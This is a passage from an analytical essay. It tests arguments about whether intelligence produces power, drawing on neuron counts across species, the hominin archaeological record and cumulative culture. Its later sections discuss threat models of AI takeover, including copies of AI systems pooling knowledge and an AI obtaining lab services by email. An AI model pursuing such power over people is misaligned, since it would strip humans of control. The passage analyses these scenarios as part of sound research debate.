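Another approach is to count neurons, the cells that process information. Much of this work comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who helped invent a counting method called the isotropic fractionator. *All brains are made of this* describes the method. Researchers cut a preserved brain into its main parts and grind each part up in detergent, which destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. This produces a known volume of liquid containing one nucleus per cell. They count the nuclei in small samples to estimate the total number of cells, then use a stain that marks most kinds of neuron to work out what share of the cells are neurons.

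The table covers the whole brain and the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language. The EQs come from one series by the psychologist Euan Macphail, reproduced on the educational website Serendip Studio. They differ a little from other published values, including the 1.3 for the elephant.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex | EQ |
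|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 71 million | 14 million | 0.5 |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion | 2.1 |
| Chimpanzee | about 390 g | about 28 billion | about 8 billion | 2.5 |
| Human | about 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion | 7.4 |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | 1.9 |

These numbers are less exact than they look. The chimpanzee's neuron counts are estimates from the size of its brain, and the human total of 86 billion comes from four men. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, used that total to argue that ours is just a scaled-up primate brain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compared the four men with the only other set he could find, five elderly women whose neurons another laboratory had counted in the same way. The men had between 79 and 95 billion neurons and the women between 62 and 72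 billion, and he found no clear explanation for the gap.

Counts for the human cortex vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. The elephant's row is based on one bull. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) cut half of its brain into 381 pieces, counted the neurons and doubled the result. The broad differences between species are larger than these uncertainties, but any conclusion that depends on a factor of two is unreliable.

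### The elephant's neurons

Davis's elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cerebellum has 45 neurons for every one in the cortex, compared with about four in most of the mammals that researchers have counted. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues speculate that the trunk accounts for the difference, because it has an extremely sensitive tip and, with no bones or joints, can bend in countless ways. If they are right, most of an elephant's neurons are there to operate its trunk.

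An elephant's cortex weighs twice as much as ours but has only a third as many neurons, because primates pack them more tightly. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution as a consequence of concerted and mosaic*, compared 41 species and found that the mass of the cortex grows roughly as the number of its neurons raised to the power of 1.09 in primates and 1.69 in the other mammals they studied. A primate cortex with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 12 times as heavy (10^1.09), whereas in other mammals it is about 49 times as heavy (10^1.69). Brain mass is a poor guide to the number of neurons when we compare an elephant with an ape, but a better one when we compare two primates, such as an ape and a human.

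### Which measure tracks intelligence

EQ became popular partly because it puts humans far ahead of every other species, but it ranks the other species less well. Capuchin monkeys have higher EQs than great apes, even though great apes are more flexible problem-solvers, and elephants have about the same EQ as walruses and camels. Deaner and colleagues, cited by Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, found that overall brain size predicts cognitive ability better than EQ does among non-human primates.

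Brain size alone can't explain differences in intelligence across mammals, because whales and elephants have the largest brains but aren't the most intelligent. Dicke and Roth (2016), in *Neuronal factors determining high intelligence*, report large inconsistencies between intelligence and both absolute and relative brain size. The number of neurons in the cortex matches intelligence more closely. It ranks humans first, followed by apes, elephants and macaques, with mice far behind.

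Whales may undermine this ranking too. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reports that the long-finned pilot whale has twice as many neurons as humans in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. That count used stereology, which involves examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) points out that counts of related hoofed animals using another method, the fractionator, suggest that no whale should have more than a few billion cortical neurons. Yet *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number in chimpanzee primary* reports that the methods differed by only about 5% for neurons in a chimpanzee's visual cortex. Until the dispute over whales is settled, the number of cortical neurons is only the best available measure. Its appeal is also suspect,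 as EQ's is, because people like measures that put humans at the top.

Behavioural tests suggest that elephants are more intelligent than mice. At least one Asian elephant has recognised itself in a mirror. Elephants have also learned to work in pairs, each pulling one end of a rope to bring food within reach, and to wait for their partner before pulling. They pull strings to get food, as do apes, monkeys and dogs, but Roth and Dicke (2017), in *Evolution of Cognitive Brains*, see no sign that any of these animals understand the mechanism. Mice learn mazes, remember for days where a hidden platform is, and learn its new location when experimenters move it. Few experimenters set elephants and mice the same task, so the comparison relies more on judgement than on scores.

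If we do use cortical neurons, the elephant has about 400 times as many as the mouse, and the human has only three times as many as the elephant. Bostrom's best answer to Davis was that a quality superintelligence must be at least as far ahead of humans as humans are ahead of elephants. The elephant's lead over the mouse easily meets that standard as a ratio, yet it doesn't give elephants dominion over mice. The lead falls short as a difference, because the elephant has about 5.6 billion more neurons than the mouse, while the human has nearly 11 billion more than the elephant.

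### Whether the earlier growth was larger

The same ambiguity affects Davis's claim about evolution. Early primates of around 50 million years ago had brains of perhaps 5 to 10 g. If we take 8 g for them and use a living chimpanzee to represent the ape from which humans descended, the two steps look like this:

| Step | Brain mass | Multiplied by | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early primate to ape | 8 g to 390 g | 49 | 382 g |
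| Ape to human | 390 g to 1,500 g | 3.8 | 1,110 g |

Davis is right about the ratios by a wide margin, but he is wrong about the increase in grams. The human step added almost three times as much brain mass as all earlier primate evolution.

Cortical neurons produce something close to a tie. The smoky shrew, with 9.8 million, can stand in for the small early mammals. From the shrew to the chimpanzee the number grows about 800-fold and from the chimpanzee to the human it only doubles, yet each step adds about 8 billion neurons. (The tie depends on the human count. With the lowest and highest averages in the review, the human step adds 2 billion or 13 billion.)

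Comparing brain sizes by ratio makes sense if every doubling adds the same amount of intelligence, and comparing them in grams makes sense if every gram does. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Biology provides arguments for each, but they concern what it takes to grow and run a brain rather than what it can do. One extra round of cell division in the embryo can double the number of neurons, which makes a doubling look like the natural unit. But a brain's energy use rises roughly in line with its number of neurons, so adding a billion neurons takes about the same extra food in a large brain as in a small one, which supports using grams.

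Davis also refers to the growth that came before "man", and the word could mean two things.

- If it means the genus *Homo*, which appeared nearly three million years ago, its immediate predecessors had brains of about 450 g. The earlier growth is then larger as a ratio (56-fold against about threefold) but smaller in grams (about 440 against 1,050).
- If it means *Homo sapiens*, which appeared about 300,000 years ago, the immediate predecessors already had brains of some 1,250 g. The earlier growth is then far larger on both scales, and our own species added only about a fifth.

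On the second reading, Davis is right whichever scale we choose, but only because he would be counting most of the growth that Bostrom had in mind as growth that brought no power. Bostrom was contrasting humans with apes, so he credited human power to the whole increase from 390 g upwards. Who is right then depends on what the large-brained species before *Homo sapiens* managed to do.

### Brains and power in the human lineage

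Skulls show brain volume, and one cubic centimetre (cm³) of brain weighs about a gram. The table lists typical brain volumes alongside the main signs of power. The dates for tools and fire come from Key (2026), *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, which reviews the archaeology of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees).

| Years ago | Hominins and typical brain volume | Signs of power |
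|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | *Australopithecus* and relatives, 450 cm³ | Oldest known stone tools |
| 2.9 to 2 million | Early *Homo*, 600 cm³ | Sharp flakes for cutting up carcasses |
| 1.8 million | Early *Homo erectus*, 550 to 900 cm³ | Hand-axes, and spread from Africa into Eurasia |
| 780,000 | Later *Homo*, about 1,000 cm³ | Firm evidence of fire use (possible from 1.5 million) |
| 600,000 to 400,000 | Later *Homo*, about 1,200 cm³ | Much more complex stone tools, then wooden spears |
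| 300,000 | First *Homo sapiens*, 1,300 to 1,400 cm³ | Flakes struck from carefully prepared stones |
| 50,000 to 10,000 | *Homo sapiens*, about 1,500 cm³ | Settlement of Australia and the Americas, and loss of many large animals |
| 12,000 to today | *Homo sapiens*, about 1,350 to 1,500 cm³ | Farming, cities, and growth from a few million people to eight billion |

The most systematic evidence on tools comes from Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*. They counted the steps involved in making stone tools. To find out how many steps an individual could manage without inherited know-how, they looked at tools used by chimpanzees and other primates, stones flaked by inexperienced people, and random flaking. These set a baseline of one to six steps, according to *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human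 evolution* (ASU News, 2024).

Tools from before 1.8 million years ago stay within that baseline. Those from the next 1.2 million years took four to seven steps to make, barely more than a beginner or a chimpanzee might manage. After about 600,000 years ago, the range quickly widens to between 5 and 18 steps. Paige and Perreault think hominins came to depend on cumulative culture at this point, with knowledge building up over generations beyond what one individual could invent.

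Hominin brains roughly doubled, from about 600 to 1,200 cm³, before stone tools became much more complicated. This is better evidence for Davis's view than anything about elephants, since hominins had hands, walked upright and were close relatives of ours. But wood survives much less often than stone. Key thinks *Homo erectus* was probably already making wooden spears long before the oldest known examples, which date from around 400,000 years ago. If so, part of the apparent delay is due to wooden tools not surviving.

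Hominins gained power in stages, starting early, so "no such effect" also understates what *Homo erectus* achieved. Its brain was much smaller than ours, but it lived from southern Africa to China and Java, a wider range than that of any living ape except humans. Fire also gave hominins control over a source of energy outside their own bodies.

These gains in power were small, though. Judging by the genetic diversity of living people, the human line had an effective population of only around 10,000 breeding individuals for much of the last million years. The actual number of people would have been higher, but still too low to suggest that humans dominated the planet.

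The loss of large animals is the first sign of human power on the scale of continents. Most of the large mammals of Australia and the Americas died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, in many places not long after people arrived. Africa, whose animals had lived alongside hominins for millions of years, lost far fewer. Researchers still disagree about how much of this loss a changing climate caused. Even if hunters caused most of the extinctions, this power was destructive, and they probably didn't intend to wipe the animals out.

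Farming began about 12,000 years ago. By then, *Homo sapiens* had had brains of roughly modern size for some 290,000 years, or 96% of its existence. If we count from 600,000 years ago, when hominin brains were already 1,200 cm³, 98% of the time passed before farming began. A large brain was not enough to bring dominance quickly, whatever the reason for the delay (shared culture is the leading candidate).

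### Neanderthals and the shrinking brain

Neanderthal brains averaged around 1,450 cm³, at least as large as ours. Neanderthals lived from Spain to Siberia, used fire and hunted large animals. They were probably never numerous, and they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, soon after *Homo sapiens* spread through Europe.

Scientific American's *An Unlikely Ascendancy*, an editorial on human origins, calls it a mystery that large-brained species such as Neanderthals "seemingly did not achieve comparable levels of cognition". But much of the evidence about Neanderthal cognition comes from what they made and left behind. It would be circular to infer from modest archaeological remains that they were less intelligent, and then cite them as a case of lower intelligence bringing less power. If they were as intelligent as we are, then they, like early *Homo sapiens*, had human-level intelligence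 without being dominant.

A difference of 50 or 100 cm³ in brain size between two human species wouldn't settle which was more intelligent. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* examined 19 male mice of the same age and found that those with bigger brains didn't have more neurons. Among the five women whose data Goriely analysed, the lightest brain, at just over 1,000 g, had practically as many neurons as any of the others, some of which were more than a third heavier.

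The human brain may even have shrunk since the last ice age. Some anthropologists find that it has lost about a tenth of its volume, from roughly 1,500 to 1,350 cm³, though they disagree about when. Others have re-examined the skulls and see no decline beyond what uneven samples and changes in body size would produce. Either way, over the same period people went from a few million foragers to a species with nuclear weapons without their brains getting larger.

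### How to measure a species' power

So far this report has used "dominance" to mean whatever humans obviously have and chimpanzees obviously lack. That definition is adequate for humans, who rank first by most measures, but how dominant other animals appear depends on the measure used.

| | Range | Total living mass | Energy used outside the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephants | Parts of Africa, and shrinking | About 0.3% of humanity's | None |
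| House mice | Every continent except Antarctica | Unknown | None |
| Ants, all species | Every continent except Antarctica | About 20% of humanity's | None |
| Humans | Every continent | 100% | About 2,400 watts per person |

The mouse has a much larger range than the elephant, mostly because people carried it around the world in their ships and grain. Its range is therefore weak evidence of what mice can do for themselves. The comparison also depends on the date, since fifty thousand years ago elephants and their relatives, including mammoths and mastodons, lived on every continent except Australia and Antarctica.

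By total mass, the elephant might win. There are about 400,000 African elephants, and at three tonnes each they weigh 1.2 million tonnes. It would take 60 billion mice of 20 g to match them, and nobody knows how many mice there are. Estimates for ants have also changed a good deal. Bostrom's endnote gave them at least three times the mass of humanity, whereas the more recent estimate in the table gives them about a fifth. Either way they greatly outweigh elephants, with brains of around a quarter of a million neurons. (The comparison is a little unfair, since there are more than 15,000 species of ant.)

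Measuring energy gives yet another result. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* puts a mouse's consumption at 0.2 to 0.6 watts, and an elephant's is around 2,000. But that difference reflects body size, and needing more food doesn't make an animal more powerful in any interesting sense. Energy captured outside the body is more informative. Humans capture over twenty times what their own bodies use, while elephants and mice capture none. Of the three measures, this one fits Davis's elephant best. By this measure, the control of fire was also the first real break between humans and other animals.

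None of the three quite measures whether an animal can get its way against resistance. An adult elephant often can. It can push over trees, dig for water and chase off lions, but it owes most of this to its weight and very little to its cortex. Even farming isn't a reliable sign of intelligence, because some ants have been growing fungus for about fifty million years.

### What one lineage can support

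Brain volume and power both rose in the human lineage over three million years, but not in proportion. Between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago, brains grew by around half while tool-making sequences stayed at four to seven steps. If we use the longest sequence as a crude measure of power, its elasticity with respect to brain size was close to zero. Brains then grew by another fifth or so while the longest sequence went from 7 steps to 18, which implies an elasticity of about 5 (1.2 to the power of 5 is roughly 2.5). Over the last 12,000 years, power grew enormously while brain size stayed the same or fell, so the calculation breaks down. The elasticity has varied too much to predict what the next increase would bring.

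This rules out a strict proportion between brain size and power, but the brain's wiring could have changed while its volume stayed the same. Key notes that features of the frontal lobe typical of later humans appeared only after 1.7 million years ago, and that a brain shape like ours came later still. Bostrom could say that the decisive gain in intelligence came late, with changes that leave little trace in a skull. He may be right, and if he is, we can't use skulls to show that the gain was small.

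The direction of causation is also uncertain. In one well-known hypothesis, which Key revises to give culture a larger part, better tools and foraging brought richer food that could feed a larger brain, and the larger brain improved the tools. Gains in power and gains in intelligence would then each help produce the other. Biologists could check whether large brains usually came first if several lineages had independently reached human levels of intelligence and power. Only one did, and its hands, diet, language and brain were all changing together.

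## Whether human power came from individual intelligence or from shared culture

Human power grew fastest after human brains had stopped growing. Many anthropologists attribute this later growth in power to cumulative culture, the knowledge that people learn from one another and add to over generations. If cumulative culture also made humans dominant in the first place, human history is weaker evidence than it seems about what one very intelligent machine could do.

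### Explorers who starved where others prospered

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that nobody is nearly intelligent enough to work out alone how to survive in any of the places where people live. They accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. But people left Africa as tropical foragers between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago and had reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. Boyd and his co-authors think people adapted to the cold mainly by developing new techniques, and that genetic change contributed little.

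The Central Inuit of Arctic Canada needed many of these techniques. Winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. People wore five layers on their feet and sewed their boots with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. To catch a seal, a hunter found its breathing hole, covered most of the opening with snow, tied a scrap of down over the rest and stood motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. The Inuit had no springy wood for bows, so they made short ones from driftwood, horn and antler and lashed a web of sinew to the back for strength.

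In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two ships and three years' food into the Canadian Arctic to look for the North West Passage. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and the whole expedition died of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik, one of the Central Inuit peoples, had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the island. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

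*How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes a similar failure in the tropical forest of the Darien, in Panama. The local Cuna people had prospered there for centuries, as had two kinds of monkey. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 Americans into the forest, ignoring the Cuna's advice. Their fishhook broke and they couldn't make another. They also failed to make usable spears, weirs or canoes, and they poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Most of them stayed alive on palm nuts, which damaged their teeth. Six had died by the time a British survey team, with Cuna guides and canoes, found the rest.

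These disasters are weaker evidence than they seem. We remember the expeditions that went wrong. Strain's men also had little time to learn. Franklin had to feed more than a hundred men in an area where the Inuit lived in small groups, and Boyd and colleagues themselves call that area unproductive even by Arctic standards. Expert hunters might also have failed to feed so many people there.

An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, fish spears or bows, although they remembered all three and the streams were full of fish. Around 1862 some Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with these tools, and the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately. Their population, which had been falling, began to grow.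 They had ordinary human intelligence and an urgent need for the tools, but had been unable to recreate them on their own.

In all these cases, culture varies while intelligence stays roughly the same. They show that human intelligence is not enough by itself to give people much power, but not that it is unnecessary. A chimpanzee brought up in a Netsilik camp would not have learned to sew boots, and Bostrom's argument is about the difference between that chimpanzee and a human child.

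### Why copying alone adds nothing

Boyd and colleagues argue that copying taking less effort than discovering can't fully explain why culture makes people powerful. Their argument also matters for machines that learn from human writing.

Suppose that knowing the right technique is worth 10 and that working it out alone costs 4. Someone who works it out gets 10 − 4 = 6. An imitator pays nothing, and so does better at first. But conditions change, and as imitators become more common, more of them copy people who copied people who learned the technique under different conditions. Imitators keep spreading until they are right only 60% of the time, when they too get 0.6 × 10 = 6. Everyone now gets 6, exactly as they would if nobody had ever imitated anyone. (The numbers are invented, but the result holds for any value and cost at which imitators and discoverers coexist.)

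Culture therefore adds to a population's abilities only if it helps the population produce new knowledge. It can do this in three ways. People can work things out for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard. They can start from a good design and make small improvements, which are much easier to find than large ones. And they can copy whoever is most successful, even if they don't know why that person succeeds. A hunter whose uncle's bow shoots further may copy its thickness, its taper and the way the sinew is plaited, even though only the plaiting matters. If enough people do this, bows get better even if nobody understands how they work.

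### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Psychologists have tested young children to find out what separates humans from apes before culture has had much effect. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a tool that would work, involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding what another person was looking at or trying to do.

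The children scored far higher than both ape species on the social tasks, but no higher overall than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

| Average share correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
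| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' gaze and aims | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that these skills make the rest of human cognition possible. But the children's lead over the chimpanzees on social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20 if learning by demonstration is left out, and each subject attempted that task only three times.

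Critics have also objected to how researchers compare apes with children. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* argues that such studies usually test apes in cages and children outside them, and that the two groups also differ in age, preparation and recruitment. Barriers affect how some animals perform. *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* describes an earlier experiment in which dogs behind a barrier were worse at following a human's cues to hidden food. But Herrmann's team put a window between the experimenter and the children too, and in another study children did as well as the test allowed with or without a barrier.

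The apes' upbringing is harder to dismiss. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that chimpanzees deprived in their first two years did worse on a test of flexible learning as adults. The chimpanzees in Herrmann's sample lived in African sanctuaries, which mostly take in orphans. They may have had fewer chances than wild chimpanzees to learn from adults, and they did worst at learning from others.

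Other animals' scores suggest that the tests are also not very sensitive to differences in ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* found no general advantage for apes over monkeys, whose brains are much smaller. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a study in which 37 parrots often did no better than chance, yet matched chimpanzees on the social tasks. If parrots can match chimpanzees by guessing, the social tasks may be a poor measure of how chimpanzees understand one another.

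The biggest problem with using the result against Bostrom is the subjects' age. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a ten-year-old child would easily beat all of them on the physical tasks. Herrmann's team attribute the older child's advantage to culture, but children's brains also mature between two and ten. The experiment shows that children are unusually good at learning from others at a very young age, but not that human general intelligence stays at the level of an ape's.

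### Pinker's cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives reasoning a much larger part in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), which develops an idea from John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, and these organisms slowly evolve defences against being eaten, such as poisons in plants and speed or armour in prey. Predators normally evolve countermeasures just as slowly, but humans can think of a trap in an afternoon, and their prey may need thousands of generations to evolve a defence against it.

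Pinker gives the example of a Yanomamö armadillo hunt in the Amazon. The hunters smoked out a burrow, sealed its other exits and dug where they thought the animal was, but found nothing. One man then tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while his companions listened at the surface for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at the first attempt. The smoking was an inherited technique, but Pinker thinks the hunters improvised some of the hunt.

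Pinker credits human success to cooperation and language as much as to individual intelligence. He notes that know-how is unusually easy to share, since someone who teaches you to fish can still fish. But he sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role. He thinks people share what they have understood, whereas Boyd and colleagues think people mostly pass on what works, often without anyone understanding it.

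The National Academy of Sciences' *Cultural Evolution and the Uniqueness of Being Human* (2010), which introduces chapters by Pinker and by Richerson and Boyd, calls culture the "proximate reason" for human success. This is fair, but a proximate reason is only the most immediate one, and intelligence could still be why humans have so much culture.

### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

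Pinker proposes a genetic test of his theory, which predicts that natural selection has acted on many human genes that affect intelligence, language or sociability. But Boyd and Henrich expect this too, because they think culture changed which genes were useful. The test therefore can't decide between Pinker and them, though it could refute the view that culture explains everything.

A better test is whether people understand the techniques they depend on. In Fiji, food taboos stop pregnant women from eating fish that are likely to contain dangerous toxins. The women agree about the taboos but explain them in quite different ways. Cooks in the Americas traditionally added wood ash to maize, which releases niacin and so prevents pellagra, a deficiency disease. Henrich reports that when researchers asked why, people said it was just their custom and wasn't necessary.

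These cases fit Boyd's account better than Pinker's, though somebody may once have understood the practices and only the explanations were lost. A case where we can see the technique develop is more informative. In 1824 a Greenland hunter called Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, which always veered off course before he could aim. He copied the rudder of a European ship, without much success. Younger hunters imitated him, made even worse rudders and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden rudders worked, and Greenlanders spent the next fifty years improving them. Reimer's reasoning was necessary, but nobody found the solution by reasoning.

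In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues, Boyd among them, tried something similar in a laboratory. Volunteers adjusted weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a rail, and each passed some results on to the next person in a chain. The wheels got faster, but the later volunteers understood them no better than the first ones had. This is good evidence that technology *can* improve without people understanding it. However, a wheel with four movable weights has so few possible designs that trial and error works well, which would not be true of a nuclear reactor.

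Both accounts are probably right about different techniques, with blind accumulation explaining the use of ash and reasoning explaining the reactor. Reasoning explains most of the more powerful technologies, so Bostrom can accept much of what Boyd and Henrich say about foragers.

### General intelligence or a gift for transmission

Bostrom had already said that intelligence became power through culture, but he didn't show that *general* intelligence made this possible. The participant in *Superintelligence 8* who questioned this also drew an inference that Bostrom had missed. If better cultural transmission made humans powerful, still better transmission should bring still more power, through more bandwidth, better languages, and better storage and retrieval. Another participant said that crediting a slight improvement in general mental faculties begged the question, and listed three more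 specific candidates from the literature: handling symbols, handling recursion (putting phrases inside phrases) and sharing intentions.

Herrmann's results favour a specific ability, but her team also mention the possibility that humans are distinctive in understanding hidden causes of all kinds, with other people's thoughts as a special case. They raise it because the children also beat the apes at three tasks about physical causes. Such an ability would be much closer to general intelligence. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes a view on which small changes to social tolerance, executive control, working memory and attention were enough to make an ape-like mind rely more heavily on social learning. Only social tolerance is specifically social, so this view supports Bostrom's use of both "slight" and "general".

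Recent experiments suggest that human culture is less special than it seemed, because other animals can also learn skills from each other that they don't work out alone. Boyd and his co-authors knew of no convincing case of animals gradually building up complex behaviour that they couldn't learn alone. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues trained bumblebees to open a two-step puzzle box that untrained bees never opened by themselves, and some other bees then learned to open it from the trained ones. In the same year Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that chimpanzees had learned from a trained companion to work a food dispenser that their group had failed to solve in three months. Humans supplied the original invention in both experiments, so the results show that animals can pass on such a skill, but not that they would develop one themselves.

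Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued, also in 2024, that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended. Other species accumulate a little and then stop, while humans keep finding new things to build on. This makes culture look less like a single ability that only humans have. *The origins of human cumulative culture* similarly reports that most abilities once thought unique to humans, such as teaching, have been found in other species. It treats advanced human cognition as a result of selection for culture rather than the original cause of culture.

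Intelligence and culture may each have promoted the other, but living in a group doesn't always favour intelligence. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) point out in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* that companions can reduce an animal's uncertainty about the world, and so its need for cognition. A group could therefore become more capable while its members became no more intelligent, or even less so.

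The history of computing shows that the ability to transmit knowledge isn't enough for power by itself either. For more than half a century, computers have been able to store and copy information almost perfectly, much better than any human can. For most of that time this gave them no power of their own, because they couldn't do anything with the knowledge.

### Alice and Bob

Grace uses the cultural explanation against the claim that an AI would overpower humanity. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob can easily get drinks from overseas, along with furniture, electronics and information. Other people's intelligence probably produced much of what Bob has. He also benefits from banks, instant messaging and other ways of coordinating with strangers that Alice never had.

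Grace concludes that human-level intelligence by itself gets you "nearly nothing". People who expect an AI somewhat smarter than a human to invent somewhat better technology than humans have are confusing a person with a society. Even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years. Expecting one slightly superhuman machine to build better weapons than such a project is wrong "by a factor of about a hundred thousand". A machine twice as intelligent as any person could earn a larger share of the technology that everyone else was already using, but it would not get technology that was twice as good.

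The example of Alice and Bob illustrates well where technology comes from, but it is a poor illustration of power over other people. Bob can get a cold drink more easily than Alice could, yet he probably has no more influence over his neighbours than she had over hers, because his neighbours share his culture. Similarly, technology that everybody had would give an AI trying to take control no advantage, so it would need something its opponents lacked.

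Grace's factor of a hundred thousand also applies to one system working at roughly human speed. She says her argument doesn't rule out great progress by many AI systems that together are more capable than a large number of people. Bostrom's superintelligences have this much capability by definition, whether they consist of many minds or one very fast one. Her argument is therefore strongest against an early takeover by a single machine slightly above human level, and much weaker against what might follow.

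### What machines can inherit

An AI doesn't have to start where Alice did. Developers train current systems on much of what people have written, which is more than any human could read in a lifetime. Grace guesses that AI systems will "easily do better than humans" at extracting information from this writing and at coordinating with each other. If she is right, the cultural explanation makes machines look more dangerous than the individual one does, because it attributes human power to the things machines would do best.

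The ability to copy machines strengthens this reply, because the copies could share what they learn without teaching one another. A hundred thousand copies of a capable system would be as numerous as the staff of the Manhattan Project. But they might accomplish less than the same number of people. Culture improves partly because people try different things and copy what works best, and identical copies are likely to try the same things and make the same mistakes.

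Machines also can't accumulate power just by absorbing what humans know, because imitators gain nothing in the long run. They have to add knowledge of their own. They could do this very quickly in fields where reasoning is enough, such as mathematics, but they would need to experiment in fields where people found techniques by trial and error, such as seal hunting and kayak building.

A lot of human knowledge isn't written down in usable form. Someone can read an account of the Inuit bow in an evening and still be unable to make one. Some knowledge is in habits that people follow without knowing why they work, such as adding ash to maize, which prevents pellagra. A clever reader who didn't know this might leave the ash out to try to improve the recipe. Similarly, when an experimenter opens a puzzle box with some pointless extra movements, children copy all of them, while chimpanzees mostly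 skip them and get the reward faster. The chimpanzees' method is better when the extra steps are pointless, but much worse when one of them matters, as the ash does.

Other knowledge is built into equipment and institutions. Grace's example is a factory, whose owner benefits from the thought that went into building it without being able to explain how it works. Soviet spies had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by the summer of 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test its own until August 1949. Soviet physicists were excellent and knew the design worked, but they still had to wait for uranium, reactors and plants to extract the plutonium.

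An AI might not need to own such things or know how they work. Bob doesn't understand the factories that supply him, and Yudkowsky's imagined AI gets its proteins by emailing an order to an existing laboratory. Grace thinks machines could probably draw on this kind of knowledge too, if people gave them the same opportunities as humans. The machine's power would then depend partly on whether people kept filling its orders.

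## Why a small gain could matter after larger ones did not

If human power came largely from accumulated culture, earlier growth in brains may have brought so little of it because cumulative culture requires a certain standard of learning. A species below that standard loses its discoveries about as fast as it makes them, even if it is much cleverer than its ancestors, while a species just above it keeps its discoveries and adds more. Davis's "much larger increase" could then have brought almost no power, and the last small increase a great deal.

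Bostrom comes close to this reply in a line from Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*. He thinks humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled the niche because we got there first. The reasoning seems to be that culture changes much faster than genes do, so the first species able to start a civilisation would build one before it had time to evolve much more intelligence.

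This may be true of civilisation, but it is doubtful for culture. If Paige and Perreault are right that hominins came to depend on cumulative culture about 600,000 years ago, evolution had some 20,000 generations to improve on the minimum before anyone began to farm.

### Henrich's model of skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out when a group's skill at something will grow and when it will decay. Suppose that N people are learning to make fishing nets, and that all of them try to copy the best net-maker. Most end up worse than the person they copied, but a few do better through luck or a useful mistake. The next generation then copies whoever is now the best. Henrich's formula for what happens to the average is:

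change in average skill per generation = −α + β(ε + ln N)

- α is the amount by which a typical copy falls short of the best person's skill.
- β is the spread of the learners' results.
- ε is a constant, about 0.577.
- ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners.

Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. On that curve, the best of N people is on average β ln N better than the group average. The group would gain that much if everyone copied the best person perfectly, but copiers fall short of that person's skill by an average of α − βε. Subtracting this shortfall from β ln N gives the formula.

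The two sides balance, and skill stays level, when ln N = α/β − ε, so the critical number of learners is e^(α/β − ε). With fewer learners the skill decays, and with more it improves. The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to learn, and it is lower for a species that learns the same skill better. The table shows what happens when the ratio falls from 8 to 7.

| | α/β = 8 | α/β = 7 |
|---|---|---|
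| Learners who do better than the person they copied | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Learners needed to keep the skill | about 1,670 | about 620 |
| Change per generation in a group of 1,000 | −0.52β | +0.48β |

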